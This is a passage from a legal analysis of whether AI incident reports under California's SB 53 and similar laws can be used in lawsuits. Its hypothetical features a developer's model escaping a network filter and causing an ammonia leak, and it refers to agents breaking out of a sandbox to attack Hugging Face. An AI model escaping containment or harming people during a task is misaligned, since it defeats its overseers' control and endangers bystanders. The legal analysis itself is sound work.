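Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities must report deaths that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, within 10 working days of learning of them. Under a rule added by the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, now 21 U.S.C. § 360i(b)(3), these reports are not "admissible into evidence or otherwise used in any civil action involving private parties" unless the person or facility that made the report knew that the information was false.

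This law has two limits that the transport laws lack. A hospital that lies in its report loses the protection, and the protection applies only in lawsuits between private parties, so the government can use the reports in its own cases.

The protection would be a poor precedent for an AI developer reporting on its own model, because the developer resembles the device's manufacturer much more than the hospital. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries, but Congress did not give their reports the same protection. MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation*, an article for device makers, discusses why some courts have admitted adverse event reports. Many of these reports are also available in a free public database.

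Companies have reason to worry about how jurors will read such reports. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting* warns that they are often incomplete, speculative and wrong. Plaintiffs may still use them to argue that a device caused an injury or that the manufacturer had notice of a problem.

Congress addressed part of this worry without excluding the reports. Under *21 USC 379v*, a safety report on a drug, device or other product does not necessarily reflect a conclusion by the company that the product malfunctioned or caused harm, and the company "need not admit, and may deny," that it did. A plaintiff can still offer the report if the ordinary rules allow it, but the company can cite the statute to argue that filing it was not an admission.

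A similar clause in SB 53 would have helped Larkfield a little. Larkfield's report disclaimed fault, but jurors could dismiss that as something its lawyers added. A disclaimer enacted by the Legislature would carry more weight, and a judge could read it to the jury. It would not help Larkfield explain the February 11 incident, because Duarte would use the report's sentence about that incident to prove what the company knew.

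### Voluntary analysis and required records

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives stronger protection than any of the device rules, but only to some documents. It lets hospitals and doctors share information about medical errors with patient safety organizations, which are outside bodies that collect it from many providers and look for ways to prevent harm. The Act protects this material, called "patient safety work product," from subpoenas, discovery and use as evidence. It also protects a hospital's internal deliberations and analysis within the system it uses to report to these organizations.

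The act does not protect the patient's medical record, billing information or other original records, even if a hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organization. It also leaves other record-keeping duties in place. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services explained in 2016 guidance that information a provider prepares to meet an outside legal obligation is not patient safety work product.

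The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). Marie Charles had suffered a severe neurological injury, and her family sued the hospital. The hospital withheld some of its adverse incident reports, arguing that it had gathered them in its patient safety system. The court ruled that the federal law did not protect the reports because Florida law required the hospital to create and keep them.

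A law like this for AI would not protect incident reports, because SB 53 requires them, or the model's logs, because they are original records. It could protect an engineer's analysis of why a model escaped, if the company had chosen to share it with an approved safety organization. That would change California law, which has no privilege for a company's criticism of itself. Duarte could still learn from the report and the logs that Larkfield's model had escaped in February, but she might not see the company's explanation of why nobody had fixed the problem.

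The act has a few exceptions. A judge in a criminal case can allow the use of protected information after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Employees can also use it in some lawsuits over retaliation for reporting a safety problem.

The table compares these rules with the position under SB 53.

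| Document and law | Discovery | Use at trial | Facts or opinions | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility accident report, Public Utilities Code § 315 | Allowed | Barred in damages suits | Bars both, but other evidence can prove the facts | Criminal cases |
| Traffic accident report, Vehicle Code § 20013 | Allowed for people with a proper interest | Barred in civil and criminal trials arising from an accident | Bars both, but litigants can get data drawn from reports | Certificate that someone did or did not file |
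| Hospital peer review, Evidence Code § 1157 | Barred | No general bar | Protects both in committee records, but not the patient's chart | Voluntary testimony, some disputes involving doctors or insurers |
| Railroad accident report, 49 U.S.C. § 20903 | Not mentioned | Any use barred in damages suits | Bars both | Covers only reports under the federal reporting law |
| Trucking accident report, 49 U.S.C. § 504(f) | Not mentioned | Any use barred in damages suits | Bars both | Covers only reports that the government requires or writes |
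| Highway hazard data, 23 U.S.C. § 407 (formerly § 409) | Barred | Barred in damages suits | Bars both, including raw data | Originals kept for other purposes |
| Device report by a hospital, 21 U.S.C. § 360i(b)(3) | Not mentioned | Any use barred between private parties | Bars both | Knowingly false reports, government cases |
| Product safety report, 21 U.S.C. § 379v | Allowed | Allowed under the ordinary rules | Company may deny that the product caused harm | None |
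| Patient safety work product, Patient Safety Act | Barred | Barred | Protects analysis, but not original or legally required records | Some criminal and retaliation cases |
| AI incident report, SB 53 | Probably allowed | Probably allowed against the developer | No special rule for either | Ordinary objections, such as the rule on later repairs |

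## Cyber incident reports and automated-vehicle crash reports

When a company reports a cyberattack under a 2022 federal law, nobody may demand the report in discovery or use it in court. By contrast, when a carmaker reports a crash involving its driving software under federal rules, the government posts most of the report online, and no special rule keeps it from a jury. SB 53 keeps reports confidential, as the 2022 law does, but like the crash-reporting rules, it doesn't address their use in lawsuits.

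### The 2022 cyber reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

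These duties have not started because CISA has not yet published the final rule they depend on. The agency proposed the rule in April 2024, missed a September 2026 target and sent the final version for White House review on October 1, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Industry and Congress objected to the proposal's breadth, and it is unclear how CISA will change the definition of a covered company, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

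Congress put the courtroom protections in the statute, at 6 U.S.C. § 681e (*Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*), rather than leaving them to CISA. No report submitted to CISA under the act may be "received in evidence, subject to discovery, or otherwise used" in any proceeding before a federal, state or local court, regulator or other authority. The wording is not limited to compulsory reports, so it should already protect a company that reports voluntarily.

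This protection is broader than the one for railroads, truckers and California utilities, which applies only in damages suits. It also prevents a state attorney general seeking penalties from using a CISA report.

Section 681e has several other protections:

- **Public records.** Reports are exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local records laws.
- **Privilege.** Submitting a report does not waive any privilege or trade secret protection. Companies that give privileged documents to other regulators usually lose the privilege, as McKesson did.
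- **Regulators.** No government may use information it obtained solely from a CISA report to regulate the company, including by enforcement action. The exception is a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA.
- **Lawsuits over the filing.** Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, but this does not stop a lawsuit over the incident itself.

The act lets federal officials use a report to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident, but the evidence rule has no exception for criminal trials. A prosecutor could apparently follow a lead in a report but not show the report to a jury.

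A company that fails to report may have less protection. If CISA suspects a missed report, it can ask the company for information, and the U.S. Code treats the answer like a report. If the company does not answer, CISA can issue a subpoena, but the clause that extends the protection to answers mentions only requests.

### Records that a plaintiff can still get

Section 681e also protects drafts, messages and other records created "for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting" a report, but nothing in the act creates a defense to discovery of any other record.

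The word "sole" makes this test hard to meet. An engineer's timeline of an attack loses protection if the company also used it to repair its systems. By contrast, some courts have let companies withhold documents that served both a legal and a regulatory purpose, as the Ninth Circuit did with an environmental consultant's work in 2004.

Attaching an old document to a report should not protect the original from discovery, because the company did not create it for CISA. The U.S. Supreme Court had to settle that question for highway data in *Guillen*, but Congress wrote the answer into the cyber law.

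The proposed rule would also help plaintiffs by requiring companies to preserve records related to an incident. Records that a company did not create for the report would be open to discovery.

### Who would report an AI agent's attack

The reporting duty falls mainly on the victim. According to National Law Review, the proposed rule requires a company to report an incident that actually jeopardizes its information or systems "without lawful authority" and has a substantial effect, such as a serious impact on safety or a major disruption.

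If the rule had been in force in July 2026, Hugging Face would have been the first company to consider reporting. It would have had to decide whether it was a covered company and whether the intrusion was substantial, which is debatable if the agents opened only five customer datasets. The more than 100 organizations that OpenAI notified of unauthorized activity would have faced the same two questions.

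OpenAI's own duty would have been less clear, because an attack launched from a company's computers does not necessarily jeopardize those computers. A lawyer could argue that an agent that breaks out of its sandbox compromises its developer's system "without lawful authority," but the drafters were probably thinking of outside hackers. CISA could settle this in the final rule.

If someone stole a developer's model weights, the developer would clearly be the victim. It would have to report the theft to CISA within 72 hours, assuming the rule covered the developer, and to Cal OES within 15 days if the theft led to death or injury.

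The ammonia leak at the Stockton warehouse shows how this could affect a lawsuit. A large cold-storage company probably belongs to the food and agriculture sector, and an intruder that opens a refrigeration valve has a serious impact on safety. The warehouse would therefore have to report to CISA, while Larkfield, whose model did the damage, might not.

| Document | Does section 681e keep it out of Maria Duarte's lawsuit? | Reason |
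|---|---|---|
| Warehouse's report to CISA | Yes | The section covers it directly |
| Staff emails about how to word that report | Yes | They had no other purpose |
| Logs from the refrigeration controls | No | The warehouse would have kept them anyway |
| Engineers' timeline, used for repairs and then for the report | No | It had two purposes |
| Security consultant's report on the break-in | Probably not | It usually guides repairs too, though lawyers may claim a separate privilege |
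| Warehouse's message telling Larkfield about the leak | No | Its purpose was to warn Larkfield |
| Larkfield's incident report to Cal OES | No | Larkfield wrote it for another agency under another law |

The rule could frustrate Larkfield most. Larkfield wants to argue that the warehouse left its controls on the open internet without a password, and the warehouse may well have admitted this in its report to CISA. But Larkfield could not obtain the report or mention it at trial, so it would have to prove the point from the warehouse's network settings and its technicians' testimony.

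### What carmakers must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has required reports of crashes involving driving software since 2021. The requirement comes from an order addressed to named companies, not a general regulation. The current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road.

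A company must report a crash on a public road in the United States if the system was in use at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. It has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to the hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to a crash after which a vehicle needed towing.

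Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems by the middle of the following month. These include crashes with more than $1,000 in expected property damage, and crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that violates the order faces penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

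The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of a crash. Notice can come from a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. NHTSA wants the information while the evidence is fresh, so a report may repeat an allegation that later turns out to be wrong.

#### The 2025 changes and what followed

In the order's third amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025, NHTSA dropped an earlier one-day deadline, added the $1,000 threshold, and mostly stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Companies no longer have to file a report in months without crashes or update an old report when they have learned nothing new.

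NHTSA issued the order in April 2025, and it lasts three years from that date. In May 2026, after receiving 14 comments, the agency announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it was keeping the order in its current form. NHTSA expects about 9,600 filings a year from roughly 110 companies. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation, but Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) does not list a proposal among the agency's late-2026 initiatives.

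#### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports on its website and updates them monthly. It removes personal information and whatever companies claim as confidential business information, which they may do for only three items:

- the version of the automation software
- whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system was designed for
- the written account of the crash

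To keep part of the written account from being published, the company must bracket those words and send NHTSA a request explaining why they are confidential, which the agency can reject. The order warns companies that NHTSA intends to publish everything else on the form.

Journalists use the data. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (February 2026) counted the crashes from Tesla's filings. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supported extending the program but objected that companies can black out written accounts, which help researchers understand how a crash happened.

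The three items are also the ones a plaintiff is likely to need most. To use an earlier crash as evidence, the plaintiff has to show that it was similar, which is hard without knowing the software version or what happened. But NHTSA's confidentiality rules concern what the agency publishes, and the order contains no clause on discovery or evidence. A plaintiff can therefore ask the company for the full report, and the company would have to rely on the trade secret privilege or a protective order.

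### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best guide to how a court might treat this kind of evidence is a lawsuit over a crash that predates the order. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

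Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla in Florida, and the case moved to federal court. They claimed that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers about it. A central claim was that Tesla knew from earlier crashes that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention.

#### The three crashes the judge allowed

The day before the trial began, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed evidence of three of the earlier crashes (*Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents*, 2025). They included a 2016 crash of a Model S and a crash in Japan, and all three happened within the three years before McGee's.

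Tesla objected that these crashes were different because the other drivers, unlike McGee, had neither a foot on the accelerator nor their hands on the wheel. Tesla said McGee's foot on the accelerator had turned off automatic braking. Bloom thought the jury could weigh those differences. One driver had been watching a movie and another was asleep, which she thought tended to show Tesla had notice that its monitoring did not keep drivers engaged.

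She excluded another 229 crashes because the plaintiffs had not given her basic facts about them. She had asked for the date, the vehicle's model and year, how its version of Autopilot differed from McGee's, the type of collision and the alleged defect, among other things. The plaintiffs had not even shown which crashes happened before McGee's.

#### The change during the trial

A week later, during the trial, Bloom partly changed her mind in the *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Eighteen of the 229 crashes appeared in Tesla's answers to requests for admission, a discovery tool that asks an opponent to concede facts. She let the jury see those answers but did not let the plaintiffs go into further detail about the crashes.

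The other 211 came from an NHTSA report on frontal collisions involving Autopilot. Bloom let the plaintiffs use those that happened before McGee's crash, but only to show that Tesla had notice of the danger. Federal courts, like California's, require less similarity for that purpose.

She relied partly on a 2023 defect report in which Tesla told NHTSA that the problem of inattentive drivers was "applicable to all Tesla models" with any version of Autopilot. This made it difficult for Tesla to argue that the earlier crashes involved different products. The ruling is an example of how a company's statement to its regulator can help an opponent, even if the opponent doesn't read the whole document to the jury.

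Bloom also wrote in a footnote that because Tesla could send software updates to cars already on the road, what it learned after McGee bought his car might be relevant. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or stop it even more easily, so a plaintiff could use warnings the developer received after releasing the model, up to the day of the injury.

#### Two agencies, two rules

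The same orders show that admissibility can depend on which agency wrote a report. Bloom excluded the National Transportation Safety Board's official report on the 2016 crash under the federal bar on such reports, though the plaintiffs could use its investigators' factual reports. The plaintiffs argued that the bar applied only to lawsuits over the crash the report described. Bloom disagreed, reasoning that a lawsuit over the same alleged design defect can result from a "matter mentioned in the report."

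She also said that her ruling did not exclude NHTSA's reports, because Congress has not passed a similar bar for them. The reports still had to meet the ordinary rules on similarity and hearsay.

#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial and complained that jurors had heard about unrelated crashes, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. Bloom refused, writing in a decision made public in February 2026 that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

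Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, joined by three other groups, supports reversal. In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A decision could change the law on earlier crashes in that circuit, but it would not bind courts in California.

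### Using a crash report against the company that filed it

A plaintiff hurt in a newer crash could offer the reports that the manufacturer filed under the Standing General Order. The hearsay rule should not exclude them, because they are the company's own statements. NHTSA compiles its published spreadsheet from these reports, so a careful lawyer would get the originals in discovery.

A company must report if its automated system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash, whether or not the system caused the crash, so the report would not by itself prove causation. An SB 53 incident report is more damaging on causation, because for a loss of control the developer has to report that the event caused death or bodily injury.

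Report counts are also easy to misuse. NHTSA does not collect mileage with the reports, and it says the program is not meant for comparing technologies. A company with more cars on the road will normally have more crashes to report. NHTSA also says that some companies put driver-assistance systems in the wrong category under earlier versions of the order. Tesla could raise these objections if a plaintiff told jurors only that its robotaxis had 14 crashes in eight months.

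### What the cyber model would mean for SB 53

If the Legislature copied the evidence rule in section 681e and replaced CISA with Cal OES, Duarte could not obtain Larkfield's incident report, and her lawyers could not use it to plan their questions. They would lose access to its sentence about the model's escape on February 11.

She could still prove the February escape. The logs existed before the report, and so did any messages engineers sent each other about the filter. Her lawyers could also ask Larkfield in writing to list every earlier escape, and question its engineers under oath. But they would have to think to ask, and they would depend on Larkfield searching its records properly.

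The copied rule could also make it harder for the state to enforce SB 53. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to report an incident. If nobody could use a report in any proceeding, the Attorney General might be unable to prove that a developer's report left out what the law requires. California would need an exception for enforcement. Without one, the rule would also keep incident reports out of cases like the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the rule on air crash reports would not do.

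The federal law could affect SB 53 reports even if California changes nothing. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent. If Cal OES accepted reports to CISA, a developer might not write a separate report for California, and its only report would be unusable in state and federal courts. California regulators could be allowed to use the information under the exception for agencies that accept CISA reports, but the ban on using the report in court would still apply.

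Cal OES would have trouble justifying that choice, because the cyber law does not cover every SB 53 incident. For example, a model could injure someone by misusing equipment it had permission to control, without attacking any computer system.

A developer that files with both agencies may argue that the federal protection also covers the California report, especially if it sends both the same text. The plaintiff has the better argument, because Larkfield would have written the California report to comply with SB 53 and not solely for CISA.

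### What the crash-report model would mean for SB 53

If California followed NHTSA's approach instead, Cal OES would post incident reports online with limited redactions. Duarte could find Larkfield's report without suing. She could also look for earlier reports from other developers, which might help her show that the industry knew models could escape through misconfigured network filters. Cal OES's anonymous annual summary will be much less useful for that.

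She would still not find the February escape, since it hurt nobody and damaged nothing. NHTSA declined in 2026 to make companies report near misses because of the extra work. A California rule that copied NHTSA's approach would also leave them out.

NHTSA's reason for publishing does not apply well to AI. The agency decided that most of the form could not be confidential because police forces and public databases already hold the same kind of information about crashes. Usually only the developer has a record of what a model did inside the developer's network. Publishing AI incident reports could also be more dangerous, because a description of how a model got past a filter might help someone repeat it.

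California could deal with that risk by letting developers redact security details, as SB 53 already does for published frameworks. The redactions would often cover how the model escaped, so a plaintiff would still need discovery to find that out.

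## Frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois, Congress and the European Union

Illinois, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring incident reports, and the main frontier AI bill in Congress would require them too. None of these measures bars litigants from using the reports, as the 2022 cyber law does. They mostly restrict what governments can release, so a litigant's best source is still the developer. Some of the reports would be more useful to a plaintiff than California's because they are due sooner, cover more events or contain more detail.

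### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The definition of a critical safety incident matches SB 53's, but the deadline is much shorter. A developer must report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred.

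A developer that operates nationally may therefore write two accounts of the same event. In the hypothetical ammonia leak, Larkfield heard from the warehouse's technicians on March 5, 2027, and reported to California on March 12. Its Illinois report would have been due around March 8. Illinois does not expressly limit the reporting duty to harm within the state, though Larkfield could argue that Illinois has no power over a leak in California.

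Maria Duarte, the injured worker, could ask for both reports in her California lawsuit. The earlier one would probably be less polished, and she could question Larkfield's witnesses about any differences. If the first report blamed the model and the second blamed a technician, a jury might want to know why the explanation changed in four days.

#### What the state can withhold

Section 15(f) exempts five kinds of record from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act:

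- incident reports sent to the agency or the Attorney General
- reports of risk assessments about a developer's internal use of its models
- unredacted audit reports that either office holds
- auditors' notes and working papers that reach either office
- "any covered employee report made under Section 30"

The last item seems to be a drafting mistake, because section 30 does not mention employees and the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court might correct the section number, but someone requesting an employee's report could argue that the exemption, as written, covers nothing. The state would then have to rely on its general exemptions, such as those for personal privacy.

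The wording of the records law also suggests that these exemptions are fairly weak. Its list of protected material includes information "prohibited from being disclosed" under the state's Digital Assets Regulation Act, while the next entry, for AI reports, covers information "exempt from disclosure." A litigant could cite this difference to show that lawmakers chose to exempt AI reports from disclosure rather than ban their disclosure.

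The act contains no clause on discovery or evidence. Section 30 provides that the act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law," and SB 53 has the same protection in its closing provisions. A developer therefore cannot easily argue that the reporting system replaced ordinary discovery. The clause also preserves the developer's existing rights, including attorney-client privilege and trade secret protection.

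#### How Illinois courts would probably treat the reports

Illinois judges have been reluctant to create new privileges. In *Harris v. One Hope United* (2015), a child welfare agency was sued over a baby's death and tried to withhold its internal review of the case. The Illinois Supreme Court refused to recognize a self-critical analysis privilege and left the question to the legislature. A developer claiming that privilege in Illinois would face the same difficulty as Litton did in California.

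The state's own notes may also be discoverable. In *People ex rel. Birkett v. City of Chicago* (1998), a dispute over O'Hare Airport, the same court refused to recognize a privilege for officials' internal deliberations, even though the Illinois records law already exempted preliminary notes and drafts. There too, a public records exemption did not amount to a privilege.

Employee reports may be easier to use in Illinois than in California, because Illinois follows the broader federal rule on employees' statements. In Illinois, an engineer's written warning that nobody had tested a network filter could therefore be used against the developer as evidence that the filter was untested. In California, a judge might admit the warning only to show that the company had been warned.

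Section 25(d) creates no new right to sue over a developer's violation of the act. A plaintiff with an ordinary negligence claim could still offer the violation as evidence, because Illinois generally treats breaking a safety law as some evidence of negligence. The developer would reply that this amounts to private enforcement of the act and, as in California, that the act is meant to prevent catastrophes.

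California and Illinois both let a developer comply with an approved federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, but Illinois also requires that the federal rule mandate independent audits. The 2022 cyber law does not mandate them, so Illinois, unlike California, prevents a developer from replacing its state report with a cyber report that no court can use.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees large developers, which must report incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

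New York agencies can refuse public requests for trade secrets and for information that would endanger someone's safety or weaken computer security. But in *M. Farbman & Sons v. New York City Health and Hospitals Corporation* (1984), the state's highest court distinguished between members of the public requesting records and litigants seeking evidence, much as the California Court of Appeal did in *Marylander*.

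New York's discovery rules are unusually helpful to an injured person. Section 3101(g) of its Civil Practice Law and Rules requires "full disclosure of any written report of an accident" that a business prepared in the regular course of its operations. The main exception is for certain police reports. A developer would have trouble arguing that a filing with the state falls outside its regular operations if the law requires one after every such incident. The rule should also cover internal accident reports that engineers write routinely.

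A lawyer's analysis prepared for a lawsuit remains protected, but New York courts generally do not protect a report that also had an ordinary business purpose.

The state could try to withhold its copy of the report. In *Cirale v. 80 Pine Street Corp.* (1974), New York's highest court recognized a qualified privilege for confidential official information when disclosure would harm the public interest. As in California, the privilege would matter mainly to a litigant who could not get the report from the developer.

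Since the end of 2021, section 4549 of the same rules has allowed plaintiffs to use an employee's statement against the employer at trial on roughly the same terms as in federal court. A developer sued in New York would therefore find it harder to exclude what its engineers wrote than one sued in California.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, 2026. As introduced, the bill would not keep any report out of court. Its only discovery clause protects outside safety verifiers in lawsuits against them.

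The bill would require reports of many more incidents than SB 53 does, because theft of model weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have to report within 72 hours to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Larkfield's model first got past the network filter on February 11, when nobody was hurt. Neither California nor Illinois requires a report of that, but the federal bill probably would, as a loss of control. Duarte would then have a dated company document, written before the leak, showing that Larkfield knew its model could get out. The Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable under the bill for the same reason.

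#### Secrecy in Washington

The bill exempts the outside verifiers' assessments, but not incident reports, from the federal Freedom of Information Act. If a journalist requested an incident report, the Commerce Department would have to rely on a general exemption to withhold it.

The exemption most likely to apply covers confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least when a business keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The FRONTIER Act lets developers submit incident reports "confidentially" and limits access to officials who need to know. Most reports would probably qualify, but a report about an attack the company had already described on its blog would be harder to withhold in full.

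None of this would stop a litigant from seeking the records in discovery, because the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C., held in *Friedman v. Bache Halsey Stuart Shields* (1984) that an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act does not create a discovery privilege. Asking the developer for the records would be simpler than subpoenaing the Commerce Department, which would be slow, and a state court generally cannot enforce a subpoena against a federal agency.

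Unlike SB 53, the bill would require the developer to give the federal government an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions. That copy would make it much riskier for a company to lose or quietly alter the original.

State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports. If a litigant subpoenaed California's copy, the state could show more easily than under SB 53 that it had received the report in confidence. A judge would still have to weigh the litigant's need, because the federal bill does not clearly forbid disclosure in court.

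#### What would happen to state reports

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors intend it to displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers would file reports with the federal government instead of Cal OES.

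Cal OES and the developer would each keep their copies of reports already filed, and a litigant could still request them from either. SB 53's public records exemption should also remain in effect, because it places no obligation on developers.

A developer might argue, more ambitiously, that the bill stops state courts from compelling it to hand over its safety test results. The bill defines risk transparency to include disclosing those results to "any State, member of the public, or other person." An injured plaintiff is a person, and a judge's discovery order is a state order.

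This argument should fail because the bill preserves "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers, and the rules of discovery apply to every litigant. Discovery is also hardly a new obligation. The exception for generally applicable laws would also help California defend its lawsuit against OpenAI, since both of the state's claims rest on laws much older than frontier AI.

#### Where the bill stands

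The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped a combined AI package would get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Trahan is now rewriting it. Under an outline she released on November 19, the preemption clause would become a federal floor, so states could keep more protective laws. As of November 29, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the new version would expand incident reporting, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If Congress does not pass the bill before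 the session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

A federal minimum standard could still displace part of SB 53, because California's reporting rule is slower and narrower than the federal bill's. California could avoid this by adopting the wider and faster reporting that its expert panel recommended in November.

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft, too, could displace state frontier AI laws. The draft has since been split into separate bills, and its rules on frontier developers are now in the FRONTIER Act.

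Two other House bills from July would create or affect channels for safety information:

- **The AI Kill Switch Act.** Under H.R. 9917, companies would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack.
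- **The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act.** H.R. 9914 went to the Judiciary Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) cites the Freedom of Information Act and a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. The 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits over the act of sharing and preserves their privileges, but it does not make a company's underlying records inadmissible.

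### Third-party audit reports as evidence

From 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor every year. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. A plaintiff in California, which does not require audits, can then read both documents.

An audit report could be much more revealing than an incident report. It must describe and explain any material failure to follow the act's rules on frameworks, transparency and related duties, including the reason for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and recommend improvements. The report lists the audit staff and includes the lead auditor's signature, so a plaintiff's lawyer knows whom to question.

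Suppose Larkfield's leak happened in March 2029, and an audit published the previous autumn had found that nobody was testing the network filter. Duarte could use the audit report in several ways, some easier than others.

She could most easily use the audit to show that Larkfield had been warned, which the hearsay rule does not restrict. Larkfield received and published the audit, so it could hardly deny knowing what the audit contained.

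Duarte would find it harder to use the report to prove that the filter really was untested. An outside auditor's findings, like METR's findings about OpenAI, are not automatically the company's own statements, and the Illinois act strengthens that objection by requiring the auditor to be independent. Larkfield published the report because the law required it to, so publication does not show that it agreed with the findings. Larkfield's own summary is the company's statement, however, and if it accepted the finding about the filter, Duarte could use it as proof.

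She could also offer the full report as a business record. Federal and Illinois courts allow such records to contain opinions if they come from a regular activity and seem trustworthy. California's rule covers records of an "act, condition, or event," so a judge there might admit the auditor's observations but exclude the conclusions. Calling the auditor as a witness would be safest.

A favorable audit would help Larkfield for the same reasons. Larkfield could call the auditor to testify that the company had followed its framework. Duarte would answer that the Illinois audit measures compliance with a company's own framework, so a company with a lax one could pass.

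#### Getting the unredacted report

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. State officials have a right to see only the redacted version, so the exemption for unredacted reports held by the state covers documents the state may never have. A plaintiff would therefore request the unredacted report from the developer.

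To protect its secrets, a developer can restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and leave them there. Subpoenaing the auditor may therefore add little, because most of the working papers may never have left the developer's office.

#### Verifiers under the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance audit much like Illinois's. The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their safety measures were adequate, which a compliance audit does not cover.

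The company would have to reply to each assessment within 14 days, describing what it had done or planned to do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether those actions were enough. The company would also have to summarize the main findings for the Under Secretary within 30 days of the assessment, including any significant concerns.

The reply could be a plaintiff's best document because it would be the company's own statement, made before the accident, about a named danger and a promised repair. If Larkfield had promised in January to test the filter and had not done so by March, Duarte would have a strong case that Larkfield was careless.

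| Document | Author | Use against the developer | Main difficulty |
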